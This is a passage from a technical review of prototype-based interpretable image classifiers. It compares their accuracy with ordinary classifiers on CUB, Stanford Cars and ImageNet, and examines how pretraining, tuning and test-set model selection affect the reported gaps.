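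On CUB, ProtoPool scored 80.3% with a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet and 85.5% with a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist. This 5.2-point gain on birds probably comes from the pretraining rather than the larger backbone, because on Cars, where both backbones were pretrained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 did no better than ResNet-34 (88.9% against 89.3%).

The original ProtoPNet benefits even more from pretraining on iNaturalist's wildlife photographs. The Deformable ProtoPNet paper retrained it on full CUB photographs with ImageNet weights, and it scored 72.4% with ResNet-34 and 74.3% with ResNet-152. ResNet-50 is between them in size, but with iNaturalist weights it scored 81.1%. The iNaturalist pretraining therefore added about 7 to 9 percentage points.

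An ordinary classifier should also benefit from iNaturalist pretraining. The baseline ResNet-50 listed for Deformable ProtoPNet scored 78.7%, a typical result for ImageNet weights. If it used those weights and iNaturalist pretraining added 7 to 9 points, it would reach about 86% to 88%. Deformable ProtoPNet scored 86.4% with this backbone, so its 7.7-point lead would disappear. This is only an estimate, since it assumes that both kinds of head benefit equally.

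Better training can make up for much of the difference in pretraining. Janusz and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 reached 84.5% on CUB from ImageNet weights. That is 2.3 points above ProtoTree and only 1.0 below ProtoPool, both of which had an advantage in pretraining.

The benefit of iNaturalist weights also depends on the task. In *This Looks Better than That*, Willard and colleagues (2024) tested prototype networks with three backbones on birds and dogs. A ResNet-50 with iNaturalist weights was the best backbone on birds by almost six points, but ResNet-50, apparently with the same weights, was the worst on dogs by 12 points.

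### Choosing a model on the test set

Researchers usually train a network many times with different settings and save several versions along the way. If they use the test images to choose which version to keep, the final score is too high, because they have picked the version that happened to suit those images best.

Carmichael and colleagues inspected ProtoPNet's released code and found that accuracy on the test set influenced training, and that none of the released implementations of the ProtoPNet extensions they discuss used a separate validation set. Researchers using CUB can easily adopt this practice because its official split has only training and test images.

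At 80% accuracy, the standard error of a score on CUB is about half a point. If 100 networks are equally good and their scores differ only through independent sampling errors, the best score will typically overstate accuracy by about 2.5 standard errors, or 1.3 points. Real networks share many of their errors, which makes the overstatement smaller, but they also differ in quality from run to run.

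Willard and colleagues tuned a prototype network for each of six backbones and selected the best model in two ways, by validation accuracy and by test accuracy. Selecting by test accuracy raised the reported accuracy by 0.2 to 2.1 points, with an average of 0.9.

Selecting models by their test-set accuracy affects the same-backbone gap less if researchers select the ordinary classifier the same way, because both scores then rise. It affects the gap more when they try hundreds of prototype networks and compare the best one with a baseline that someone else trained once. It also puts newer and more careful work at a disadvantage. For example, Carmichael and colleagues tuned PixPNet on a validation set, then had to compare it with published scores that may have benefited from the test set.

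### ProtoPNet with a new similarity measure and better tuning

Willard and colleagues wanted to know whether prototype networks had improved after 2018 because of better designs or better tuning. They built a common framework, ProtoPNeXt, for swapping parts of different prototype networks, and gave each design the same amount of computing time.

They tested three designs on full CUB photographs. The first was the original ProtoPNet, which measures the distance between a patch vector z and a prototype p. The second replaced distance with cosine similarity, the angle-based measure that Deformable ProtoPNet uses:

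cos(z, p) = (z · p) / (‖z‖ ‖p‖)

If a model compares vectors by distance, a patch's vector can point in the same direction as a prototype's and still count as distant because the two differ in length. The third design also used cosine similarity and added the movable pieces of Deformable ProtoPNet.

Willard and colleagues tuned the settings with a Bayesian search. After each training run, a simple statistical model estimates how accuracy depends on the settings, and the search uses this estimate to pick the next combination. The settings included the learning rate, the number of prototypes per class (from 1 to 16), the number of added layers and the weights of the cluster and separation terms. Each search was limited to 12 GPU-days, or three days on four GPUs. They trained on 90% of the official training images and validated on the other 10%.

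Cosine similarity made the biggest difference. On all six backbones, the first cosine network in the search was more accurate than the best distance-based network found in 12 days of tuning. Tuning alone therefore couldn't bring the original ProtoPNet, which uses distance, up to the level of its successors.

Prototypes with movable pieces were no more accurate overall than fixed ones. With the best models chosen on validation images, the fixed prototypes were ahead by an average of 0.6 points, and the movable ones were never ahead by more than 0.2. The movable design has more settings and takes longer to train, so a longer search for good settings might bring it level with the fixed one.

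The next table compares the fixed design with earlier results.

| Backbone | Ordinary classifier | ProtoPNet, retrained | Deformable ProtoPNet | ProtoPNeXt, chosen on validation images | ProtoPNeXt, chosen on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 76.0 | 74.2 | 74.7 |
| VGG-19 | 71.3 | 72.6 | 76.1 | 74.1 | 74.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 76.0 | 72.4 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 75.3 |
| ResNet-50 (iNaturalist) | 78.7 (weights unclear) | 81.1 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 87.0 |
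| DenseNet-121 | 78.2 | 74.0 | 78.9 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.0 | 75.4 | 80.8 | 80.7 | 80.9 |

*Accuracy on full CUB photographs, in percent, as listed by Willard and colleagues. One of their tables has the DenseNet and VGG headings swapped, which this table corrects.*

Willard and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity and careful tuning are enough to give the original ProtoPNet the best accuracy of any prototype network on CUB. Their evidence better supports their other conclusion, that researchers may have credited the wrong innovations for earlier gains.

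ProtoPNeXt beats Deformable ProtoPNet on only two of the six backbones, and only when its best model is selected on test images. The leads are 0.6 points on ResNet-50 and 0.1 on DenseNet-161, both too small to be meaningful. The DenseNet-161 lead may not exist, since the Deformable ProtoPNet paper reports 81.2% for that backbone rather than the 80.8% used in the comparison. When the model is selected on validation images, ProtoPNeXt matches Deformable ProtoPNet on these two backbones and trails it by 1.8 to 3.4 points on the other four. ST-ProtoPNet, which the comparison leaves out, had already reached 88.0% on full photographs with ResNet-50.

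Some of Deformable ProtoPNet's gain may have been misattributed to its movable pieces, even if ProtoPNeXt, which leaves them out, is less accurate. Deformable ProtoPNet improved on the retrained ProtoPNet by an average of 4.9 points across the six backbones. ProtoPNeXt improves on the same baseline by 3.3 points when the model is chosen on validation images and by 4.1 when it is chosen on test images. The simpler changes therefore recover between two-thirds and five-sixths of the gain.

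Whether a tuned ProtoPNet still trails an ordinary classifier also depends on whether researchers select the tuned model on validation or test images. Only three backbones allow a reasonable comparison, because the VGG networks are weak baselines and the pretraining of the ordinary ResNet-50 is unclear. On these three, ProtoPNeXt trails by an average of 1.2 points when selected on validation images and 0.1 when selected on test images. The accuracies of the ordinary classifiers come from published work without a comparable search, so equal tuning might widen either gap.

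In a second experiment, Willard and colleagues tuned for accuracy and explanation quality together by multiplying accuracy by a prototype score. This score averages the consistency and stability of the prototypes with a measure of how few there are. Across three backbones and two designs, the prototype score rose by 2.8 to 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, while accuracy changed by between −1.5 and +1.3 points. The best of these networks reached 86.2% on full photographs with 253 prototypes, about an eighth of ProtoPNet's 2,000. Much of the apparent trade-off between accuracy and clear explanations may therefore come from not tuning settings for both.

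Later work has adopted these methods. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) uses cosine similarity and Bayesian tuning for its ProtoPNets. In most experiments, it keeps the network with the highest validation accuracy after projection.

### Three prototype networks under one protocol

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) retrained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net under the same conditions, with 50 tuning trials for each dataset and a separate test set. All three models used a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights, cropped images and a 7 by 7 grid of patches.

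| Model | CUB, one protocol | CUB, published | Cars, one protocol | Cars, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2 | 79.2 (ResNet-34) | 82.6 | 86.1 (ResNet-34) |
| ProtoPool | 67.3 | 85.5 (iNaturalist weights) | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0 | 82.0 | 85.8 | 86.5 |

*Accuracies in percent. The published figures for ProtoPool and PIP-Net come from ResNet-50.*

All six scores are lower than the published ones, and the ranking on birds changes. ProtoPool has the highest published accuracy of the three on CUB, 6.3 points above ProtoPNet, but under a single protocol it has the lowest, 2.9 points below ProtoPNet. Losing its iNaturalist weights is a likely reason, since ProtoPool drops 18.2 points on birds but only 5.6 on cars, where its published result also started from ImageNet weights.

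A shortage of training images doesn't explain the low scores. Schlinge and colleagues pooled each dataset and split it again, using 52.5% of the images for training. For CUB that is about 6,190 photographs, slightly more than the 5,994 in the official training set.

The training conditions are a more likely cause. The tuning covered learning rates, schedules and training length but left the weights of the loss terms at their original values. PIP-Net originally used a grid of 28 by 28 patches, which gives 16 times as many places where a prototype can match. Schlinge and colleagues also changed the colors of training images more than the ProtoPNet and ProtoPool teams had. They expected lower accuracy and describe the conditions as suboptimal, because they mainly wanted to test the explanations.

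The experiment therefore provides good evidence that the published ranking of these networks depends on the conditions, but little evidence of how accurate they can be. It also can't measure the gap between prototype networks and an ordinary classifier with the same backbone, because Schlinge and colleagues trained no ordinary classifier. Borrowing a baseline from another paper doesn't solve this, because the gap then depends on which paper is chosen. PIP-Net's 74.0% on CUB is 1.4 points above the ordinary ResNet-50 of Carretero and colleagues but 10.5 points below that of Janusz and colleagues.

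### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A fair test of the prototype constraint starts the prototype network and the unconstrained classifier from the same pretrained weights and uses the same images, cropping, resolution and train-test split for both. It compares single networks with each other, or ensembles of the same size.

Identical training settings can favor one head, so each head should get its own search for good settings, with the same computing budget. Researchers should choose the best settings for each head on validation images, then use the test images only once. Publishing both networks' predictions for every test image would also allow a paired statistical test.

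Recent studies each meet some of these conditions:

| Study | Ordinary classifier | Starting point | Tuning | Images used to choose the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNeXt | copied from an earlier paper | same pretraining, except possibly for ResNet-50 | extensive for the prototype networks only | separate validation images in one version, test images in the other |
| Schlinge and colleagues | none | same weights for all prototype networks | 50 trials per dataset | separate validation images |
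| OPAL | trained by the same team | same weights | identical settings for both heads | separate validation images |
| ProtoQuant | listed, but its training not described | same frozen backbone | described for ProtoQuant only | apparently the same images as for the final score |

OPAL and ProtoQuant come closest to a fair comparison. Carretero and colleagues control the conditions well in OPAL but have low baselines, while Janusz and colleagues have strong baselines in ProtoQuant but say little about how they trained them. A direct way to resolve the disagreement would be to tune OPAL, ProtoQuant and an ordinary linear head on the same ConvNeXt-Tiny for 12 days each, the time Willard and colleagues spent tuning each of their designs.

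## ImageNet results with conventionally trained backbones

Willard and colleagues could train each design many times in 12 days of tuning because CUB has only 5,994 training images. ImageNet has 1,281,167, about 214 times as many, so an equally thorough search with the same number of passes over the data would take about 2,570 GPU-days, or seven years on one GPU. The computation required is one reason researchers hardly tested prototype networks on ImageNet for years. Six years after ProtoPNet, Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor (2024) described their experiments in *InfoDisent* as the first with a prototypical network on the full dataset.

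### Scaling ProtoPNet to 1,000 classes

ProtoPNet's last layer has one weight for every pair of prototype and class, so it grows with the square of the number of classes.

| Quantity | CUB | ImageNet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes, at ten per class | 2,000 | 10,000 | 5 |
| Last-layer weights | 400,000 | 10,000,000 | 25 |
| Similarities per image, on a 7 by 7 grid | 98,000 | 490,000 | 5 |
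| Training images | 5,994 | 1,281,167 | 214 |
| Training patches to search during projection | 293,706 | 62.8 million | 214 |

The prototype head alone would still fit on a modern GPU. At 4 bytes per number, the 10,000 similarity maps take about 2 megabytes per image, or 2 gigabytes for a batch of 1,024 images, although training needs several copies. Comparing an image's 49 patches with 10,000 prototypes of length 128 takes about 63 million multiplications, while a ResNet-50 needs roughly 4 billion to process the image.

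Retraining the backbone takes longer than keeping it frozen. With a ConvNeXt-Tiny on CUB, Janusz and colleagues measured 22.0 seconds per pass with a trainable backbone and 11.5 seconds with a frozen one. Scaled up by a factor of 214 for ImageNet, a pass would take 78 or 41 minutes, so 30 passes with a trainable backbone would take about 39 hours on one GPU of the same type. One run of that length is feasible, but a ProtoPNet needs many. Carretero and colleagues point out that the extra loss terms in such networks compete with one another and that researchers have to rebalance them for each dataset.

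Some researchers also doubted that prototype networks suited ImageNet at all. Struski (2024), in *Interpretability and explainability of deep models*, argued that prototypes respond to local differences, which works for birds, dogs or cars, whose classes share a general form, but not for ImageNet, whose classes don't. A red crown helps identify a bird because other birds have crowns to compare it with, but a spider has nothing comparable to a clock face. That ought to make clocks and spiders easier to tell apart, however. Variety within a class seems a more serious problem, since ten patches may not cover all the forms a clock can take.

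Struski and colleagues and Janusz and colleagues write that earlier prototype networks did poorly on ImageNet, but neither group gives scores for them. The closest substitute is Stanford Dogs, whose 20,580 photographs come from ImageNet. On full dog photographs, Struski and colleagues list ProtoPNet at 76.1% with ResNet-34, 78.1% with ResNet-50 and 75.4% with DenseNet-121, which is 8.4, 9.3 and 8.7 points below the corresponding ordinary classifiers. TesNet trails them by only 1.7 to 3.3 points, so not all prototype networks lose as much accuracy on dogs as ProtoPNet, the original design.

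### InfoDisent

Struski and colleagues freeze the backbone of a network that already classifies ImageNet and replace the network's head. Their prototypes are the backbone's channels. A channel is one coordinate of the patch vectors, taken at every position in the grid.

In an ordinary network, a channel rarely stands for one recognizable thing. If A is the weight matrix that the usual head applies to the averaged patch vectors z, then for any invertible matrix U,

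A · avg(z) = (A U⁻¹) · avg(U z)

One could therefore mix the channels in any way and unmix them in the last layer without changing a single prediction. Ordinary training has no reason to keep each visual feature in its own channel. InfoDisent's head is meant to separate them:

1. A matrix U rotates every patch vector. The rotation preserves lengths and angles but distributes the information differently over the channels.
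2. For each channel, the head keeps only the highest positive value and the lowest negative value in the grid, and adds the two. A channel with the values 3.0, 0.5, 0.2 and −1.0 gives 2.0, whereas averaging would give about 0.7.
3. The head multiplies these sums by class weights, none of which may be negative, to get the logits.

Training adjusts only U and the class weights. The head does best when a few patches carry most of a channel's information, because the second step discards nearly the whole grid. Struski and colleagues show what a channel represents by displaying the five training patches where it is most active.

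A channel lowers the logit when the sum in the second step is negative, even though the non-negative weights are meant to allow only positive reasoning, such as "this is a hen because it has this comb". The explanations show only the positive peaks, so they can leave out evidence against a class.

They also leave out much of the evidence in favor. *SIDE* (Dubovik, Struski and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with SwinV2-S, a vision transformer, in which 21 of 768 prototypes were active above a threshold of 0.2 and the top four contributed only 30% of the class score. *SIDE* also notes that InfoDisent can't have more prototypes than the backbone has channels. SwinV2-S has 768 channels, which allows less than one prototype per ImageNet class.

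Dubovik and colleagues propose SIDE to address both problems. It adds a layer that expands the channels into a larger set of prototypes, then prunes all but the strongest class weights before further training. With an average of five prototypes per class, only 5,000 weights remain for the 1,000 classes. SIDE also gives each class an independent probability, so several similar classes, such as snakes, can all score high. Dubovik and colleagues report that SIDE with SwinV2-S is more accurate on ImageNet than InfoDisent and uses fewer than nine prototypes per prediction on average.

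### ProtoQuant's codebook

ProtoQuant also freezes the backbone, but its prototypes are separate vectors, so their number doesn't depend on the number of channels. Janusz and colleagues call each prototype a code and the full set a codebook, and their rule of thumb is ten codes per class. On ImageNet that means 10,000 codes and ten million class weights, the same as in a scaled-up ProtoPNet. They trained the ImageNet models on four GPUs with 96 gigabytes of memory each, so the size of the head was evidently not the main obstacle.

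The first stage builds the codebook without class labels. It uses the frozen backbone to turn the training images into patch vectors and assigns each vector to the code with the highest cosine similarity. Gradient descent then moves each code c towards its assigned vectors z by reducing the average of ‖z − c‖². This is a form of clustering. Each code ends up near the average of its vectors, so it need not coincide with a real patch, and no projection step moves it onto one.

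The second stage trains the new head. At each position in the grid, the codes compete for the patch vector z:

p_m = exp( cos(z, c_m) / α ) / Σ_k exp( cos(z, c_k) / α )

Janusz and colleagues set α to 0.1. Their formula uses α as a multiplier, but they also write that smaller values sharpen the competition, which is true only if α is a divisor. With α as a divisor, if a patch has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with one code and 0.6 with another, the first code's score is e³, or about 20, times the second's.

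After max pooling, each code m has a single score s_m, and the logit is a weighted sum:

logit of class c = Σ_m W_cm · s_m, with every W_cm ≥ 0

Only the weights W change in this stage. The scores are positive, so a code can never count against a class, unlike a channel in InfoDisent. In one explanation for a photograph of a daisy, the training patches that best match a single shared code come from several classes.

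### Accuracy on ImageNet

Janusz and colleagues compare ProtoQuant with InfoDisent on three backbones. *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) lists InfoDisent's results for several older convolutional networks, and the InfoDisent paper adds results for two transformer-based networks, Swin-S and MaxViT.

| Backbone | Ordinary classifier | InfoDisent | Gap | ProtoQuant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
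| ResNet-34 | 73.3 | 64.1 | −9.2 | – | – |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 66.6 | −7.8 | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | 80.85 | 67.80 | −13.05 | 77.86 | −2.99 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.70 | 79.20 | −1.50 | 80.13 | −0.57 |
| Swin-S | 83.4 | 81.4 | −2.0 | – | – |
| MaxViT | 83.4 | 83.3 | −0.1 | – | – |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.14 | 82.80 | −1.34 | 82.87 | −1.27 |

*Accuracies in percent, gaps in percentage points.*

Half a point is a clear difference on ImageNet, so only InfoDisent with MaxViT ties with an ordinary classifier. InfoDisent is about two points less accurate than the ordinary classifier with ViT-B/16 and Swin-S, and the gap is far larger with the older convolutional networks, although Struski and colleagues write that their approach matches the classical models. ProtoQuant is clearly more accurate than InfoDisent on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 and ties with it on ConvNeXt-Large.

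The ViT-B/16 row needs a correction. Besides its patch vectors, a vision transformer carries an extra vector called the class token, and the usual head uses only that one. Prototypes have to match patches, so Janusz and colleagues used a version fine-tuned with a head that averages the patch vectors. It scores 80.70%, while the usual version scores 81.07%. For someone who starts with the usual version, the full loss with ProtoQuant is

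−0.94 = −0.57 + (80.70 − 81.07)

The baseline in InfoDisent's own paper is 81.1%, so InfoDisent's accuracy loss is 1.9 points rather than 1.5. Some of ProtoQuant's lead over InfoDisent on this backbone may come from the fine-tuning.

InfoDisent loses much more accuracy on the ResNets and DenseNet-121 than on the newer backbones. The number of prototypes doesn't explain the difference, since ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels and ViT-B/16 has 768. In a transformer, each patch vector already contains information from all the others, so keeping one or two patches per channel may discard less. But InfoDisent also loses little on ConvNeXt-Large, which is convolutional, so this can't be the whole explanation. The gap depends on the dataset too, because InfoDisent with ResNet-34 scored 83.5% on cropped CUB images, 1.1 points above the ordinary classifier that Struski and colleagues trained.

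OPAL scores only 0.6 points below its baseline on ImageNet, but that baseline is about four points below the ordinary ResNet-50 in the table. The doubts about its baselines on birds and cars therefore apply to ImageNet too.

### InfoDisent's 13-point drop

Janusz and colleagues describe InfoDisent's result on ResNet-50 as a drop of about 13 points. The drop's true size depends on which ResNet-50 weights Struski and colleagues started from. PyTorch's torchvision library offers two sets trained on ImageNet. According to PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021), the older set was trained for 90 passes over the data and scores 76.13%, while the newer set was trained for 600 passes with much stronger augmentation and scores 80.86%.

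The baselines in the EPIC and ProtoQuant papers match the newer set. Struski and colleagues don't say which weights they used for InfoDisent. Borycki and colleagues, who include Struski and Tabor, list InfoDisent's 67.8% beside a baseline of 80.8%. This is some evidence that InfoDisent used the newer weights, but the baseline may come from Borycki and colleagues' own experiments.

If InfoDisent started from the older weights, its accuracy dropped by 8.3 points. That would fit its losses of 9.2 points on ResNet-34 and 7.8 on DenseNet-121 better than a 13-point drop does. In that case, up to 4.7 points of ProtoQuant's 10.1-point lead would come from a better starting network, but InfoDisent's drop would still be nearly three times ProtoQuant's on the same architecture.

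### The gap to the best models

The highest prototype score in the table is InfoDisent's 83.3% with MaxViT. Google's CoCa, an unconstrained model from 2022 that was pretrained on billions of images, reached 91.0% after fine-tuning. Using that score as a minimum for the best unconstrained accuracy,

−7.7 = −0.1 + (83.4 − 91.0)

Almost all of the deficit is the difference in accuracy between two unconstrained classifiers, as it was on birds and cars. Any higher unconstrained score would widen the deficit. The comparison leaves out ComFe and other prototype heads on DINOv2, whose backbones had much broader pretraining than those in the table.

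### Accuracy inherited from the backbone

Most of the accuracy of a prototype head on a frozen backbone comes from training done without prototypes. ProtoQuant reaches 77.86% with ResNet-50, 1.7 points above the older ordinary ResNet-50. The improvement came from PyTorch's better training recipe, but a table that used the older network as its baseline would show a prototype network beating its unconstrained counterpart.

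A small gap on frozen features shows that a prototype head can reproduce most of an ordinary classifier's accuracy, but not that a network trained with prototypes from the start would learn equally good features.

The gap could overstate or understate the accuracy lost by classifying with prototypes of object parts. The backbone learned its features together with an ordinary head, so they suit that head, and a backbone trained with prototypes might lose less accuracy. But each patch vector can already encode much of the whole image, so the gap may be small partly because a prototype matches a whole object, such as a beagle, rather than one of its parts.

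Carretero and colleagues similarly argue that methods that explain frozen classifiers can't reshape the features, so the features limit the quality of the prototypes. Janusz and colleagues' measurements on birds give this some support. They define a prototype's purity as the share of its ten most similar patches that show the same body part. ProtoQuant's prototypes average 0.47. PIP-Net, which trains its backbone and uses a finer grid, reaches 0.93, but only about 0.35 when restricted to ProtoQuant's coarser grid and a largely frozen backbone. Because the grid and the training changed together, the comparison can't separate their effects.

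The two ImageNet methods also differ on the benchmark that alters pixels outside the highlighted patches. On CUB with a transformer, InfoDisent's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 67.2%, while ProtoQuant's fell only from 85.2% to 84.9%. However, ProtoQuant's highlighted regions moved much more than InfoDisent's, so its explanations were less stable than its decisions. Janusz and colleagues attribute this movement to inaccurate methods of displaying the regions.

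### EPIC and the zero gap

EPIC exactly matches the accuracy of the ordinary classifiers that Borycki and colleagues list, scoring 73.3% with ResNet-34, 80.8% with ResNet-50 and 84.4% with ConvNeXt-Large. It uses the identity that motivated InfoDisent, but keeps average pooling. A matrix U mixes the channels, and the last layer's weights change from A to A U⁻¹ to undo the mixing, so every logit stays the same.

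Suppose there are two channels, the averaged feature vector is (2, 1), and a class has the weights (1, 1). The first channel contributes 2 to the logit and the second contributes 1, for a total of 3. Rotating the channels by 45 degrees turns the vector into (2.12, −0.71) and the weights into (1.41, 0). The logit is still 3, but the first channel now contributes all of it.

Both breakdowns are correct, and infinitely many others are possible. Borycki and colleagues choose one by training U for purity, which they define differently from Janusz and colleagues. A channel's purity is its value at the patch where it is most active, divided by the length of the whole vector at that patch. Purity is 1 if every other channel is zero there. Only U changes during training, which takes up to 16 hours on one GPU for the larger ImageNet models. EPIC then explains a prediction by showing training images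 for the channels that contributed most to it.

EPIC's prototypes explain a decision that the network made without them. Changing U changes the prototypes but never the prediction, whereas changing the prototypes in InfoDisent or ProtoQuant can change the prediction. EPIC classifies from an average over the whole image, but its explanation highlights the patches where each channel is strongest and omits negative contributions. Borycki and colleagues describe EPIC as a post-hoc method, one that explains an existing model. Its zero accuracy gap follows from the algebra, so it is not evidence that a network can classify by prototypes without losing accuracy.

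User studies of InfoDisent and EPIC showed participants the explanations for a model's top two classes and asked which class the model had chosen. Each study had 60 participants per dataset, who answered 20 questions each, and guessing would give 50%. On the bird dataset CUB, participants were right 64.7% of the time with InfoDisent and 55.0% with EPIC. On ImageNet, the figures were 59.3% and 56.8%. Each figure is based on 1,200 answers, so the standard error of a difference is about two points if the answers are independent. InfoDisent's advantage is therefore clear on CUB, where it loses little or no accuracy, but could be chance on ImageNet, where it usually loses more.

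## Results with frozen foundation models

InfoDisent and ProtoQuant use backbones trained on ImageNet's labels. Other researchers put prototype heads on frozen foundation models, which are trained on much larger image collections, often without labels. They usually compare these heads with a linear probe, a single linear layer trained on the same frozen features. *ComFe* (Mannix, Hodgkinson and Bondell, 2024) reports that its prototype head was more accurate than a linear probe on ImageNet and on cars but less accurate on birds.

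### Why DINOv2 suits prototype heads

Most of this work uses DINOv2, a family of vision transformers from Meta. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained the largest, ViT-g, on 142 million images without labels. They then trained three smaller versions to imitate it: ViT-S (21 million parameters), ViT-B (86 million) and ViT-L (300 million).

The training compares two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The student has to match the teacher's output for a different crop of the same image and for individual patches that only the teacher receives. The patch task matters for prototypes because it makes each patch vector informative on its own. Without it, accuracy on a segmentation benchmark fell by almost 3 points, while ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.5 points.

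After this training, which uses no part labels, similar parts have similar vectors, even in different photographs. When Oquab and colleagues matched patches between pairs of images, the wing of a plane matched the wing of a bird, and an elephant's parts matched across large changes of pose.

ProtoPNet has to retrain the backbone to create such groups. With DINOv2 the groups already exist, so the head only has to learn where they are, which takes little compute. Mannix and colleagues trained ComFe on CUB with ViT-L in half an hour on one GPU. They used the same settings for every dataset except ImageNet, where they changed only the batch size and the number of passes through the data.

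DINOv2's pretraining data also gives it an advantage. Oquab and colleagues searched the web for images resembling the training sets of several benchmarks, and included a million each for CUB, Cars, Oxford-IIIT Pet (Pets), Oxford Flowers and FGVC-Aircraft (Aircraft, 100 aircraft models). They removed near-duplicates of the test images. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) attributes the smallest DINOv2's lead over the paper's compressed model on Aircraft and Cars to this search.

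Two heads on the same DINOv2 backbone share this benefit, but ProtoPNet and its early successors did not have it. ComFe's 8.4-point lead over ProtoPNet on CUB (87.6% against 79.2%) is therefore weak evidence of which head is better. For a similar reason, *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) compares its frozen-feature classifier only with others that use the same features.

### How ComFe classifies an image

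ComFe has two kinds of prototype. Image prototypes summarize regions of the current photograph, and class prototypes are learned vectors that stay the same for all photographs. The network classifies an image in five steps:

1. The frozen backbone turns the image into patch vectors. A 224-pixel image gives 256 of them.
2. A transformer decoder condenses the patches into five image prototypes. It starts from five learned query vectors, and each query gathers information from the whole grid.
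3. The network compares every patch with the five image prototypes by cosine similarity. A softmax turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1, so a patch might belong 90% to the second image prototype and 10% to the fourth.
4. The network compares each image prototype with all the class prototypes in the same way, which gives it a probability for every class. There are three class prototypes per class and equally many for "background".
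5. Each patch inherits class probabilities from the image prototypes it belongs to. The highest probability that any patch gives a class becomes the image's score for that class.

In symbols, with a_ij for the share of patch i that belongs to image prototype j, and q_jc for the probability that image prototype j belongs to class c:

score of class c = max_i Σ_j a_ij · q_jc

Suppose a patch on a wing belongs 90% to an image prototype that is 95% clay-colored sparrow, and 10% to one that is entirely background. The patch's probability for the sparrow is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. If no other patch scores higher, 0.855 is the photograph's score for the species.

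Mannix and colleagues divide the similarities to the class prototypes by 0.02 before the softmax, so a prototype with a similarity of 0.9 gets e⁵, or about 150, times the weight of one with 0.8.

On CUB, one of the five image prototypes consistently covers the head, one the wings and tail, one the body, and two the background. ComFe often classifies the head as background, apparently because one of the background prototypes represents birds' heads in general.

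### ComFe against a linear probe

Mannix and colleagues compare ComFe with the linear probes that Oquab and colleagues published for the same three backbones.

| Dataset | ViT-S: ComFe / probe | Gap | ViT-B: ComFe / probe | Gap | ViT-L: ComFe / probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.0 / 81.1 | +1.9 | 85.6 / 84.5 | +1.1 | 86.7 / 86.3 | +0.4 |
| CUB | 87.6 / 88.1 | −0.5 | 88.3 / 89.6 | −1.3 | 89.2 / 90.5 | −1.3 |
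| Cars | 91.1 / 81.6 | +9.5 | 92.6 / 88.2 | +4.4 | 93.6 / 90.1 | +3.5 |
| Pets | 94.6 / 95.1 | −0.5 | 95.3 / 96.2 | −0.9 | 95.9 / 96.6 | −0.7 |
| Aircraft | 77.5 / 74.0 | +3.5 | 81.1 / 79.4 | +1.7 | 83.9 / 81.5 | +2.4 |
| Flowers | 99.0 / 99.6 | −0.6 | 99.3 / 99.6 | −0.3 | 99.4 / 99.7 | −0.3 |

*Accuracies in percent, gaps in percentage points.*

The accuracy gap is more closely related to the subject of the photographs than to the number of classes. ComFe trails on birds, pets and flowers at every backbone size, and leads on cars, aircraft and everyday objects. It also leads on ImageNet, which has more classes than the datasets where it trails, which have 37 to 200.

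Some of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance, including the half-point loss on CUB with ViT-S and ComFe's 0.4-point lead on ImageNet with ViT-L. The two 1.3-point losses on CUB are borderline, at just over two standard errors. The leads on Cars are far too large to be due to chance.

The linear probe on Cars improves by 8.5 points from the smallest backbone to the largest, while ComFe improves by only 2.5. The small backbone evidently has most of the information needed to tell car models apart, but a linear layer can't extract it.

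ComFe benefits from registers on the largest backbone, ViT-L. Registers are extra vectors where a transformer can store information about the whole image instead of overwriting patches of plain background. With them, ComFe reaches 87.2% on ImageNet, 90.0% on CUB and 94.5% on Cars. Mannix and colleagues list no linear probe for this backbone, so the gap with registers is unknown.

### ProtoFM

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me why*, built a head that is closer to ProtoPNet. Their network, ProtoFM, passes each patch vector from a frozen ViT-B through a small trained projector and compares the result with prototypes shared by all classes. For each prototype, it averages the few highest similarities, whereas ProtoPNet keeps only the highest. It then sums these averages using positive class weights.

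Training starts with 300 prototypes, and a penalty removes those that contribute little, leaving 74 on CUB and 76 on Cars. A typical prediction uses six or seven of them. The head has 1.3 million trained parameters, compared with 32 million for ComFe on a ViT-B.

ProtoFM scored 86.3% on CUB, 3.3 points below the published linear probe's 89.6%. It scored 92.4% on Cars, 4.2 points above the probe's 88.2%, and 95.1% on Pets, 1.1 points below the probe's 96.2%. These gaps have the same signs as ComFe's.

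The linear probe isn't an exact baseline, because Turbé and colleagues used a ViT-B with registers for ProtoFM but copied the probe's scores for a ViT-B without them. They also tried OpenCLIP, a foundation model trained on captioned images. With that backbone, ProtoFM's accuracy fell to 77.4% on CUB but rose to 93.6% on Cars. The 8.9-point drop on CUB was far larger than ProtoFM's gap to the linear probe.

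### DINO-QPM

Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn's *DINO-QPM* (April 2026) reported the most favorable result on these two datasets. Their model isn't strictly a prototype network, since it never computes a similarity to a stored example. They object to prototypes because a network's measure of similarity may not match a person's.

DINO-QPM represents each class by a handful of features. A feature is a number computed at every patch and averaged over the image, so a map of its values shows where it responds. Training has three stages:

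1. A four-layer network turns each frozen patch vector into 512 features, and an ordinary linear layer classifies the image from their averages.
2. An optimization program selects 50 of the 512 features and assigns exactly five to each class. It favors features that correlate with the class and differ from one another.
3. The four-layer network trains again with this assignment fixed. The logit of a class is now the plain sum of its five features, with no weights to learn.

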